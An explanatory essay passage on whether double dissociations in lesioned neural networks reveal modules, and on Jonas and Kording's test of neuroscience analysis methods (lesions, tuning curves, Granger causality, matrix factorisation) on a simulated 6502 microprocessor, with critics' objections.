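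√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10) = 10

Suppose a neurologist considers a gap of 25 points worth publishing. That is 2.5 standard deviations, and a normally distributed gap is at least that large in each direction about 0.62 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 patients, we should expect about six who are better at task A by at least 25 points and six who are better at task B by the same margin. The chance of finding at least one of each is over 99 per cent among 1,000 patients and about 21 per cent among 100.

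The answer depends heavily on the correlation. If it is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4.5 points, and a gap of 25 points will practically never occur by chance. So before drawing conclusions from two remarkable patients, a researcher should know how many patients they were chosen from and how closely the two abilities usually correlate, neither of which appears in a report on a single patient.

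Juola and Plunkett's own results probably exaggerate the variation somewhat. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun gained or lost changed its score on irregular nouns by 5 percentage points. They also damaged the network at the stage of training where they expected it to be most fragile, because they were looking for interesting patterns of error.

Bullinaria's arithmetic raises a further doubt about the bell-curve explanation. When an output depends on many small, independent contributions, random losses tend to average out, and a hundred times as many contributions reduces the relative variation about tenfold. A brain has far more cells than any of these networks has units, so scattered random damage should affect two brains much more evenly than two networks. But a stroke destroys a whole patch of neighbouring tissue, along with everything the patch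 contributed. The bell-curve explanation is therefore more plausible for strokes than for scattered damage, provided that the contents of a patch vary from person to person in ways nobody can see from outside.

### What counts as a module

Bullinaria doesn't accept Plaut's network as a counterexample to his own conclusion about large distributed networks. The network can be damaged in two places, which contribute to concrete and abstract words to different degrees, so opposite deficits are to be expected. He thinks the only disagreement is whether to call the two places modules and, describing himself as a cynic, suggests that everyone would be less confused if they stopped using the word.

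Plaut's two pathways are specialised, since one carries signals from the letters and the other repairs patterns of meaning. If a double dissociation only has to show that one part matters more for task A and another matters more for task B, then the inference was correct for this network.

Neuropsychologists have usually wanted to conclude more than that. Plaut's later commentary, *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, describes the older picture of the mind as a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of information. On that picture, PW and CAV would suggest separate components for abstract and concrete words, but the network has neither. Its clean-up units repair all meanings, and concrete words need more repair. Calling those units a concrete-word module would confuse the effect of damaging them with their function.

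Bullinaria's reply also doesn't address Plaut's other finding, that random damage to one pathway can produce either deficit. If so, a pair of patients doesn't even establish that there are two specialised places. Bullinaria's warning about small networks may apply to this finding, because each of Plaut's intermediate and clean-up layers had only 10 units. A much larger version of the network might show less variation between lesions, which might make the two pathways easier to tell apart.

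McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, give a similar example from child development. They trained a network to form regular and irregular past tenses, which it did perfectly when intact. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it learned 75 per cent of the regular verbs but only 22 per cent of the irregular ones. In another version, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending from the network 60 per cent of the time, as if a child had trouble hearing the final sound of "liked" or "loved". That version learned 38 per cent of the regular verbs and 97 per cent of the irregular ones. The opposite deficits correctly suggest that two different things had gone wrong, but one was a problem with hearing, and the network had no separate systems for regular and irregular verbs. McClelland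 and Lupyan don't defend the simulation as an accurate model of children.

Everyday cases work the same way. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods by almost entirely the same process, so these allergies are not evidence of separate digestive systems. In another of the paper's examples, the dissociation depends entirely on backup strategies. A healthy person uses their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on the blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can't reach the fruit but can write from a chair. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) used a simple electrical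 system to make the point that a double dissociation does not require a dedicated part for each task.

Bullinaria eventually produced a double dissociation in a large distributed network himself. He was trying to explain why Virginia Marchman had found that damage to a past-tense network harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, when he had found the opposite. Their results differed because she had shown her network the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Frequent training protects a verb from damage, as does following a rule, and in her network frequency had the larger effect.

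Bullinaria then trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of about 30 to 1, the two advantages were closely balanced. Light damage mostly harmed the regular items, and heavier damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. He then compared the loss of hidden units with the loss of connections at carefully chosen severities, and obtained opposite deficits that passed the stricter test, even though the networks had no modules or specialised pathways.

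He asks whether such a careful balance is too unnatural to matter. It may not be, because English has something like it. Rarely used irregular verbs tend to become regular or disappear, so most of the survivors are common. A patient who loses regular verbs but keeps irregular ones may therefore just be keeping the verbs he used most.

### Evidence to be weighed

Some defenders of double dissociations say that the critics have refuted a claim that few people make. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never relied on a special rule of logic for inferring modules from double dissociations. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of their data, and that explanation can turn out to be false. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out as early as 1968 that the conclusion does not follow with certainty, and later called the inference a pragmatic argument, which he thought made it no less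 valuable. Davies thinks the network studies mainly contributed new explanations for researchers to compare.

This is a fair description of careful practice, but the field sometimes claimed more. Teuber himself wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper as claiming that double dissociations should, at the very least, yield a classification of the mind's subsystems. The damaged networks are good evidence against claims that strong.

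They are a much weaker argument against using double dissociations at all. How far a finding supports one theory over another depends on how probable each theory made it. Suppose a theory with two modules makes it almost certain that we will find a pair of patients with opposite 25-point gaps. In the calculation above, the theory without modules gives such a pair a 21 per cent chance among 100 patients, so finding one favours modules by nearly 5 to 1. Among 1,000 patients, both theories make the pair almost certain, so finding it barely favours either theory.

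Models that read all words through one network could reproduce KT's trouble with irregular words, including his tendency to pronounce them as if they were regular. They could not reproduce the deficit of WB, who read real words well but could not read made-up words at all. Bullinaria and Chater acknowledged that this was a serious problem for those models, but denied that double dissociations have any special status among data. Chater later added that WB's deficit alone would have been enough to cause the problem. If no version of a model can lose one ability and keep the other, a single patient who does so is evidence against it.

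The absence of a double dissociation is also hard to interpret. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that contains two modules of 100 units each. If an experimenter removes 20 units at random, the chance of missing a particular module is only about 0.3 per cent, so nearly every lesion damages both modules and neither task fails alone. A stroke has a better chance of hitting just one module if cells that work together lie close together. Whether damage can reveal a module therefore depends partly on where its cells are, which a diagram of the mind's components does not show.

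## The simulated 6502 microprocessor: what was done and found

Jonas and Kording tested seven methods on the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They wanted a system closer in complexity to a nervous system than Lazebnik's radio was. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that neuroscientists can't tell whether an analysis will work on recordings from a million neurons, because nobody has such recordings, and can't tell whether the recordings are worth making, because nobody can test the analysis. Jonas and Kording hoped to escape this deadlock by using a simulated chip, which provides complete recordings straight away.

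### How a processor works

A program is a list of numbers in memory. The processor fetches a number, decodes which instruction it stands for, carries out the instruction and moves on to the next one. The 6502 has 56 instructions, and each of them does very little. This program adds 2 and 3:

| Numbers in memory | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 169, 2 | put 2 in the accumulator |
| 105, 3 | add 3 to the accumulator |
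| 133, 128 | copy the accumulator to memory location 128 |

The accumulator is a register, a small store inside the processor that holds one eight-digit binary number. Other registers include X, Y and S. When the number 105 arrives, the decoder switches on control wires that send the accumulator's contents and the number 3 to the arithmetic unit and bring the result back. If the accumulator holds 2, the result is 5 only when no carry is left over from an earlier addition. A few status bits record facts about the result, such as whether it was zero.

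A clock signal alternates between 0 and 1 about a million times a second and keeps the steps in order. The program above takes seven clock cycles. The processor reads from memory in the first six and writes the answer in the seventh. A wire called the read-write signal indicates to the memory whether each cycle is a read or a write.

The arithmetic unit adds binary numbers column by column, the way children learn to add decimal numbers at school. For example, 2 + 3 in binary is 010 + 011. The right-hand column gives 0 + 1 = 1. The middle column gives 1 + 1, which is 0 with 1 to carry, and the carried 1 goes in the left-hand column. The result is 101, or 5. A small circuit called a one-bit adder handles each column. It is made of logic gates, which compute functions such as AND and OR, and each gate is made of a few transistors that act as switches.

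Students of electrical engineering learn to explain a processor mostly in terms of units such as registers and adders, with little mention of individual transistors. Similarly, an explanation of memory might refer to a region of the brain without mentioning any particular cell. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards the explanation of the processor that students learn.

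### From a chip to a simulation

The designers of the 6502 laid it out by hand on drafting boards, so there was no computer file of its circuit. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe how they recovered the circuit from the chip. They removed the packaging with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its silicon base and photographed it again. Then they traced the outline of every region of metal and silicon. A transistor sits wherever a control wire crosses a conducting strip of silicon, so they could use simple geometric rules to derive a complete list of transistors and connections from the outlines. The team made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected them. According to Visual 6502, the team's project site, preserving the chip took one person about six weeks of spare time.

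The list contains 3,510 switching transistors. Another 1,018 transistors are "pull-ups", which hold a wire at 1 unless a switch connects it to ground. The photographs don't show which transistors are pull-ups, so the team inferred this from the circuit. Visual 6502's *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors* describes the process as partly guesswork. The team also traced the Atari's graphics chip and simulated the two chips together. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the simulated pair could run real Atari games. This is a good independent check, because the games would be very unlikely to run if the wiring were badly wrong.

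Jonas and Kording used an optimised simulator that calculated the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. It computed 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the real chip runs at least a million, so one second of a game took about 17 minutes to simulate.

*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* served as the chip's "behaviours". A fourth game, *Asteroids*, was available but didn't produce pictures reliably. Each game ran for ten simulated seconds and drew more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and the team had not reconstructed the hardware for the controls. The recordings therefore show a console starting up and displaying pictures.

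In some ways this chip should be easier to analyse than a brain. Its switching transistors are all of one physical kind, it does the same thing on every run, and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it. Jonas and Kording consider it closer in scale and specialisation to a roundworm's nervous system than to a mouse's.

### Sorting the wiring diagram into types

Many neuroscientists hope that a complete wiring diagram of a brain, called a connectome, will reveal its types of cell and its recurring circuits. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had already written an algorithm for finding them. It assumes that every part belongs to a hidden type, and that the probability of a connection between two parts depends only on their types and on the distance *d* between them:

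p = 1 / (1 + exp((d − μ) / λ))

Here μ is the distance at which the probability of a connection is one half, and λ sets how gradually the probability falls with distance. (The full model rescales *p* to lie between a minimum and a maximum.) Each pair of types has its own μ and λ. If μ is 100 micrometres and λ is 20, parts 60 micrometres apart connect with a probability of 88 per cent, and parts 140 micrometres apart with a probability of 12 per cent. The algorithm searches for the number of types and the assignment of parts to types that best account for the actual wiring.

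Jonas and Kording first tested the algorithm on invented wiring diagrams in which they knew the type of each part. It recovered the types well when they were distinct and poorly when the parts varied continuously. On a mouse retina, its results largely matched anatomists' broad classes of cell, but it merged many of the finer ones.

They then applied it to the part of the 6502 that contains the registers X, Y and S. One group it found consisted of clocked transistors, which store binary digits. Two consisted mostly of transistors that act as inverters, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled the connections between the three registers and a data bus, a set of wires that several parts of the chip share.

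In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented these groups as types that a computer architect would recognise, but in 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive" and said that it came nowhere near explaining how the processor works. The two assessments are compatible. The groups are real and reflect the transistors' place in the circuit, but the algorithm could not identify what any group was for. Jonas and Kording worked that out from the original schematics, which a neuroscientist doesn't have. A biologist might also mistake the groups for different kinds of component, but the transistors are physically alike and differ only in how they are connected.

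The simulation would have been impossible without the wiring diagram, but it also required knowing exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists do not have the equivalent knowledge for each neuron in a connectome.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, although they describe this as removing it.

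The two kinds of damage can have opposite effects. In an inverter, a pull-up holds the output at 1, and a transistor brings it down to 0 whenever the input is 1. The output is always 0 if the transistor is stuck on and always 1 if it is missing. The chip may keep working with one of these errors but fail with the other.

A switch that is stuck on can break even a program that does not need it. The registers should connect to the shared data bus only when the decoder signals them to. If register Y's switch is stuck on, Y can interfere with numbers that other registers send, even if the program never uses Y. The failure would show only that the program can't run with the switch stuck on, not that it needs the switch.

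Jonas and Kording report these results:

| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| one | 186 | 5% |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one count must be slightly off. The error is too small to affect any conclusion.

The 186 transistors in the last row could mislead an experimenter, who might call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor if disabling it stops that game but not the other two. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

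A hypothetical instruction shows how a transistor can be essential to only one game. Suppose the 6502 had an instruction called MIRROR that reverses the order of the eight digits in a binary number, so that 00000110 becomes 01100000. Suppose also that *Donkey Kong* uses MIRROR during start-up to draw the right half of a symmetrical picture from the left half, while the start-up code of *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* doesn't use it. Damage to a transistor used only by MIRROR would then stop *Donkey Kong* without affecting the other two games, even though the transistor only helps reverse digits.

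The label also depends on when the experiment ends and which games it includes. If *Pitfall* used MIRROR a second after its first frame, the damage would affect *Pitfall* too, but only after the experimenter had recorded a success. If the experimenter added a fourth game that used MIRROR at start-up, the transistor would no longer seem specific to *Donkey Kong*.

In a May 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version uses the more cautious "uniquely necessary", which is still a little too strong for a transistor that is stuck on, since the game may have failed because of interference.

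The lesion results also support a correct conclusion about the chip as a whole, that the games mostly rely on the same machinery. Of the 1,946 transistors whose lesions stopped at least one game, 1,560 (80 per cent) stopped all three. The 1,565 transistors in the first row may still have functions, like the detectors in the smoke alarm. Some may belong to instructions that none of the games used during start-up, and others may normally be on at the moments that matter, so that forcing them on changes nothing important.

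Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. Lesioning transistors during a program that only adds would at least show which ones addition depends on. Kording makes a similar suggestion in slides for a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, and adds that experimenters should look for interventions that have few effects at once. Isolating one operation is hard in an animal, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement together.

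### Tuning to the brightness of a pixel

Neurons communicate mostly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on as the chip's nearest equivalent of a spike, and tested whether a transistor's spike rate depended on the brightness of the picture.

For each pixel, Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps and noted the pixel's brightness. They averaged the counts for each level of brightness to get the transistor's tuning curve. They used *Space Invaders* because it covered the available levels most evenly, although each game has only a few colours.

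A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel. Some had a simple tuning curve with one peak, like a cell that prefers a particular stimulus, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors and say that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game.

Suppose that the console clears its memory while the screen is dark and then draws a bright picture. A transistor that helps count through memory locations might spike 40 times per 100 steps in the dark stage and 10 times in the bright one. Its tuning curve would accurately show that it spikes much more when pixels are dark, but the transistor would behave the same way if the screen were switched off.

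An experimenter could expose this mistake by changing only the brightness of the picture. If the transistor's activity stayed the same, brightness could not be what drives it. Neuroscientists often control the stimulus this way, so the chip experiment most resembles studies that record an animal's brain during natural behaviour and look for correlations afterwards. In his slides, Kording recommends running many programs and relating the activity to instructions instead of pixels. That would probably work much better, but the experimenter would have to know that the chip has instructions.

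### Spike words

Jonas and Kording next analyzed many transistors at once. They picked 64 at random from those with close to average activity and recorded them for the first 100 milliseconds of *Space Invaders*. At each moment, they wrote a 1 for each transistor that spiked and a 0 for each that didn't. The resulting string of 64 digits is called a spike word.

The transistors were strongly coordinated as a group, even though most pairs were only very weakly correlated. Jonas and Kording tested for coordination by counting how many spikes each word contained, before and after shuffling the data to break up any coordination between transistors. Shuffling would have made no difference if the transistors had been independent, but it drastically changed the distribution of these counts.

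This is possible because a rare event that involves every transistor barely affects the correlation between any two. Suppose each of 64 transistors spikes independently 5 per cent of the time, but a common signal makes them all spike together once in every thousand moments. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.02, even though all 64 would practically never spike at once without the signal.

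Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in recordings from neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. On the chip, the analysis correctly detected coordination but did not show its source or purpose. The transistors interact in very simple ways, and even a shared clock can make many of them switch together. Finding this pattern in a brain is therefore weak evidence that the brain processes information in a special way.

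### Regional averages and their rhythms

An electrode in the brain often picks up the combined activity of many cells near its tip. Neuroscientists call the slower part of this signal the local field potential. Brain scanners also average over a region, but they measure changes in blood oxygen instead of voltage.

Jonas and Kording imitated this on the chip by adding up the switching of transistors around a chosen point and smoothing the result over time. They weighted nearby transistors more heavily, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 micrometres. A transistor 500 micrometres away counted 61 per cent as much as one at the point itself, and one a millimetre away counted 14 per cent as much. The chip measures only 4 by 3.5 millimetres, according to Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*, so each signal combined activity from a substantial part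 of it.

The averages taken while the chip ran *Donkey Kong* looked much like recordings from brains. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the frequency divided the strength by about the same factor. Jonas and Kording had expected a few sharp peaks.

Neuroscientists often take a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system adjusts itself to the border between order and disorder. Some also think that rhythms reveal how brain regions communicate. Neither interpretation makes much sense for the 6502, because its designers specified every connection and nothing on the chip adjusts itself towards such a border.

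The rhythms were real, but they were by-products of the computation. Suppose a chip running at a million clock cycles per second repeats a loop that takes 10 cycles. The regions involved will show a rhythm of 100 kilohertz. Adding an instruction that does nothing for two cycles will slow the rhythm to about 83 kilohertz without changing the loop's result. A rhythm can therefore show that something repeats without showing what the chip is computing.

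The clock is an exception, because the chip depends on its rhythm to keep the steps in order. Jonas and Kording note that rhythms in the brain may also act as clock signals. To find out whether a particular rhythm matters, an experimenter would have to change it and see whether the computation's result changes.

### Granger causality between regions

The regional averages also provided the data for a test of functional connectivity. Granger causality is a measure of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. To test whether *x* Granger-causes *y*, a researcher first predicts *y* from its own recent past, and then predicts it again with the recent past of *x* included:

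y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + error

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₖx(t−k) + error

The researcher fits the coefficients *a* and *b* separately for each equation to minimize prediction error. If the second equation predicts clearly better, *x* Granger-causes *y*. A common measure of the strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first equation's error variance to the second's. If the variance falls from 4 to 3, for example, the strength is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

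Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction. A falling barometer can Granger-cause a storm because it helps predict the storm even for someone who knows all the recent weather, but breaking the barometer would not prevent the storm. Jonas and Kording used conditional Granger causality, which includes the other recorded signals in both equations. This removes many links that exist only because of a third signal, provided that signal was recorded.

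They took signals from five regions. Two were parts of the decoder, and the others contained status bits, registers and parts of the accumulator. For each game they used 100 stretches of one millisecond, and they predicted each signal from its previous 20 values. The results were mixed:

| Link | Granger causality | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| decoder to status bits | found | exists |
| decoder to registers | found | exists |
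| registers to accumulator | found | exists |
| between the two parts of the decoder | found in *Donkey Kong* | the parts work independently |
| accumulator to registers | not found in *Pitfall* | exists |

The false link in the decoder is easy to explain, though Jonas and Kording did not trace its cause. Both parts respond to the same instructions. If one tends to respond slightly earlier, its activity will help predict the other's, and none of the five signals records the instruction that drives both. A transistor between two regions also contributes to both regional averages, which could add to the effect.

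The link from the accumulator to the registers may instead be missing in *Pitfall* because the game didn't copy numbers along it often enough during the recording for the method to detect it, even though the chip can do so. A method based on activity can at best find the connections in use, which may be fewer than those in the wiring diagram.

Even so, this analysis produced more correct statements about how information moves through the chip than most of the others. Its results indicate that the decoder influences the registers and that the registers influence the accumulator, but not that the decoder interprets instructions or that the accumulator holds the results of arithmetic. In his slides, Kording asks how one could make this method work and answers "No idea!", as he does for spike words and regional averages.

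### Six components for 3,510 transistors

The last analysis used the activity of all 3,510 transistors. That is too many separate signals to make sense of, so Jonas and Kording reduced the data's dimensionality with non-negative matrix factorisation. This technique describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals, where neither the signals nor the weights can be negative.

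For example, three transistors measured at four moments might have the activity 1, 0, 1, 0 for the first, 2, 0, 2, 0 for the second and 0, 3, 0, 3 for the third. Two shared signals, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, are enough to describe all three. Each transistor's activity is one of these signals multiplied by a weight. The first transistor is the first signal times 1, the second is the first signal times 2, and the third is the second signal times 3.

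In general, the recordings form a table *X* with one row per transistor and one column per moment. The method looks for a table of weights *W* and a table of signals *H* whose product is as close as possible to *X*, by minimising the sum of the squared differences:

‖X − WH‖²

Jonas and Kording used the first 100,000 time steps of each game, so their table had 351 million entries. They allowed six shared signals, or components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. *W* and *H* together had about 621,000 entries.

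To find out what the components meant, they compared the ones from *Space Invaders* with 25 signals whose purpose on the chip they already knew. One component closely followed the first signal of the 6502's two-phase clock, and another followed the second, which is high when the first is low. A third followed the read-write signal, which shows whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

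This is the clearest success of the seven analyses. The method had no information about clocks or memory, but it extracted three signals that an engineer would consider important. The result may look stronger than it is, because six components and 25 known signals give 150 possible matches, and Jonas and Kording say they show particularly interpretable ones. They also chose the number of components by how interpretable the results were. The clock match is unlikely to be chance, because a signal that controls so much of the chip should be easy to find in its activity. For a weaker match, it would be useful to know whether the same component appears in other games or with a different number of components.

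A neuroscientist who found such a match in a brain would often conclude that the brain "cares about" that variable. On the chip this would be roughly correct, since the processor needs both the clock and the read-write signal. But the clock is the same whether the processor is adding, comparing or copying numbers, and the read-write signal shows when the processor writes an answer but not how it computed that answer. The signals that account for most of the activity can therefore be important to the machine but reveal little about what it computes.

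Jonas and Kording see several ways to improve the analysis. They recorded only the start-up of three games, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. The method can only add signals together, while a logic gate may respond only to a combination of inputs. The method also cannot represent a hierarchy, such as an adder made of gates, which are made of transistors.

### Looking for an adder

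Jonas and Kording claim that neuroscientists would not understand a processor "given the approaches they are currently taking", not that they are incapable of understanding one. A better theory would have helped, because an analyst who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

Such a search would be quite different from the seven analyses. A one-bit adder has three inputs, which are the two digits in a column and the carry from the previous column. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 when at least two are. Because three binary inputs have only eight combinations, an experimenter who could isolate a small circuit and set its inputs would need at most eight trials to find out whether it behaves as an adder, since a single wrong output would rule it out.

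To try this, the experimenter would already have to suspect that the chip represents numbers in binary and adds them column by column. Few people would get that idea from tuning curves or rhythms. The problem is much worse for a brain because, as Jonas and Kording point out, the number of possible models is enormous, and most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from the same kinds of analysis they tried on the chip.

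## Objections to the microprocessor study and replies

Jonas and Kording's results divided neuroscientists even before the preprint came out. Jonas presented them at an MIT workshop in 2015. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some listeners said they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, while others told him he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man.

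The study can be read as making a weak claim, that complete recordings and the standard analyses are not enough to explain how a system computes, or a strong one, that those analyses don't work on brains. Jonas describes the project's goal in the weak sense, as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such analyses give. But Jonas and Kording come close to the strong claim when they write that there seems to be "little reason to assume" that the methods would be more meaningful on brains. Some early readers did too. The economics blog Marginal Revolution went straight from the misleading *Donkey Kong* transistors to the question of what to make of lesion studies on brains.

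### A brain is not a processor

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A computer is supposed to respond the same way every time, while a brain's responses vary. Brains have backup circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change whenever they learn. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski concludes that we shouldn't expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

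Jonas and Kording concede nearly all of this. They add that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and tell readers to be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. An Atlantic article gives the same reply to critics who say the brain is not a computer.

This reply works well for lesions. Backup circuits hide the effect of removing a single part, as the smoke alarm's two detectors did, so a brain with more backups should be harder to study with single lesions.

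The chip's lack of noise can make causes harder to detect with Granger causality, which tests whether one signal improves a prediction made from another signal's own past. Suppose a wire on the chip alternates perfectly between 0 and 1. Its past already predicts it without error, so no other signal can improve the prediction, and the method will miss even the oscillator that drives the wire. If the wire were slightly irregular, as a neuron is, the oscillator's past might improve the prediction. Jonas and Kording applied the method to regional averages, which are much less regular than a single clock wire, so it is unclear how much this affected their results.

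Tuning curves are another partial exception. Jonas and Kording grant that tuning curves are arguably more justified for brains than for the chip, because brain areas are more strongly modular. But they warn that this modularity may be an illusion, since close studies of single areas have found cells with very different responses.

Sejnowski's objection defeats the strong claim if the chip is the only evidence for it, because a method may depend on some property that brains have and the 6502 lacks. The objection doesn't affect the weak claim, because one system is enough to support it.

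### Good methods, used carelessly

Critics accuse Jonas and Kording of attacking a straw man because of how they used the methods. Experimenters usually start from a hypothesis, design tasks that differ in only one respect, and check one method's results against another's. Jonas and Kording instead recorded the start-up of three games and ran the analyses one after another. They themselves call this a test of the "naïve use" of the methods.

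A small change to the program in the previous section shows how a designed task could help. The program puts 2 in the accumulator and then adds 3 with instruction 105. Replacing 105 with 9 makes the chip apply OR to each pair of binary digits instead, so 010 and 011 give 011, or 3, rather than 101, or 5. Both instructions fetch a number from memory, take the same time and leave the result in the accumulator, but only addition needs a carry. An experimenter could lesion each transistor in turn, run both programs and list the lesions that break the addition but not the OR. The list should consist mostly of circuitry for addition and the wires that select it, which is much closer to an explanation than a list of *Donkey Kong* transistors.

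Jonas and Kording suggested something similar, but they chose the games as the chip's equivalent of natural behaviour and pointed out that nobody can run custom code in an animal. Comparing addition with OR also requires the experimenter to know already that the chip has instructions and that these two differ mainly in the carry. A neuroscientist who compares two tasks can only guess which operations the brain performs in one and not in the other.

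A good hypothesis could supply some of that knowledge. Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, apply the lesson of the microprocessor study to research on tinnitus, which is hearing a sound that has no outside source. Like Jonas and Kording, they think that a theory would have led researchers to look for adders. But they also cite a warning from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, that "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win." They take this to mean that testing one verbal hypothesis after another will never reveal a mechanism. They want researchers to build computer models that can perform the task being studied, then compare the models' activity and behaviour with those of brains.

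The objection considerably limits the study's conclusion. The study shows what exploratory analysis of natural behaviour found on a chip, which may be far less than a skilled laboratory could find with well-chosen programs. But Jonas and Kording intended to target exploratory analysis. They set out to test the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, and that large recordings analysed with advanced algorithms will lead to fundamental insights. If progress depends on clever tasks and good hypotheses, that belief is wrong, or at least incomplete. Not every neuroscientist considered the target a straw man. The neuroscience blog post *Brains and Car Engines, revisited* (2017) says that the paper "directly and effectively criticizes most of the approaches we use".

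### The games are software

The 6502 can run any program that fits in its memory, and every program uses the same transistors, so asking which transistor serves *Donkey Kong* is a bit like asking which piano key serves a particular sonata. Sejnowski says that in the brain, by contrast, "the software is the hardware".

The December 2017 blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* develops this objection most fully. It argues that computers can run thick layers of software because they are roughly a million times faster than nervous systems. An engineer building the same abilities from very slow parts would have to put most of them directly into the hardware. We should therefore expect more of a brain's functions than a computer's to be located in specific regions. This fits 150 years of neurological cases, in which damage to a particular region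 very often causes a particular loss. The author thinks a fairer test would lesion the chip and look for deficits in general computing.

A reader's comment under the post gives the example of a computer simulating a neural network that recognises cats. The computer calculates the network's neurons one at a time, using the same transistors for each, so removing a single transistor may disturb every neuron in the simulation. The reader compares this to removing a gene from all the neurons in a brain.

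On MetaFilter, a discussion site, another commenter suggested lesioning the program's memory instead of the processor, and said that hackers had been doing essentially this since the 1970s. For example, in the program that adds 2 and 3, replacing the stored 3 with 0 changes the answer from 5 to 2, which shows what that memory location contributes. After reading the paper, the commenter agreed that another user's criticism of the suggestion was fair.

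According to the 2017 post, Jonas replies that we can't be sure the brain has no vast software layer. That is true, but it is a weak defence, because the neurological cases are at least some evidence against such a layer. A better defence is that experimenters can mislabel parts that serve many purposes whether or not the system runs software. Plaut's reading network ran no programs, and a neuropsychologist could still have called its clean-up units a module for concrete words.

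The objection also applies to only two of the seven analyses. The lesion and tuning-curve analyses related transistors to a game or its picture. In the other five, Jonas and Kording compared facts about the hardware with each other, such as whether the registers influence the accumulator. The mismatch of levels is therefore a good reason not to use the 186 transistors that each stopped only one game to estimate how often brain lesions mislead, but it does not answer the criticism of the methods that found rhythms or false links.

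### How much understanding is enough

Several of the analyses found real features of the processor, including the clock, the read-write signal and some of the links between regions. Any method fails if the standard for understanding is high enough, and one objection in the 2017 post is that people use "understanding" too rigidly, as if partial knowledge were worth nothing.

Jonas and Kording did set a standard, which is the account of instructions, registers and adders that students learn. *Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, describes this as an "undergrad level understanding" of the circuit. That doesn't seem too high for a field that hopes to explain how the brain computes. Zador applied much the same standard when he told Science News that neuroscientists can attribute functions to brain areas but "don't actually understand how the brain computes". The standard would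 be too high for a doctor who only needs to predict which abilities a patient will lose.

A more serious problem is that nobody can measure how much an analysis has helped someone towards an explanation. Without such a measure, Jonas and Kording could write in 2015 that their algorithm for analysing wiring "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor", and then play down the same result in 2017.

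Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, try to set a formal standard for reverse-engineering a neural circuit. They build on Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a system can fix it. To meet their standard, people must be able to say how to give the circuit a different desired behaviour with the fewest possible changes, where each change alters what one part computes at one moment. They must produce these answers with a program of limited length, so that they can't store a copy of the whole system and try every possible set of changes.

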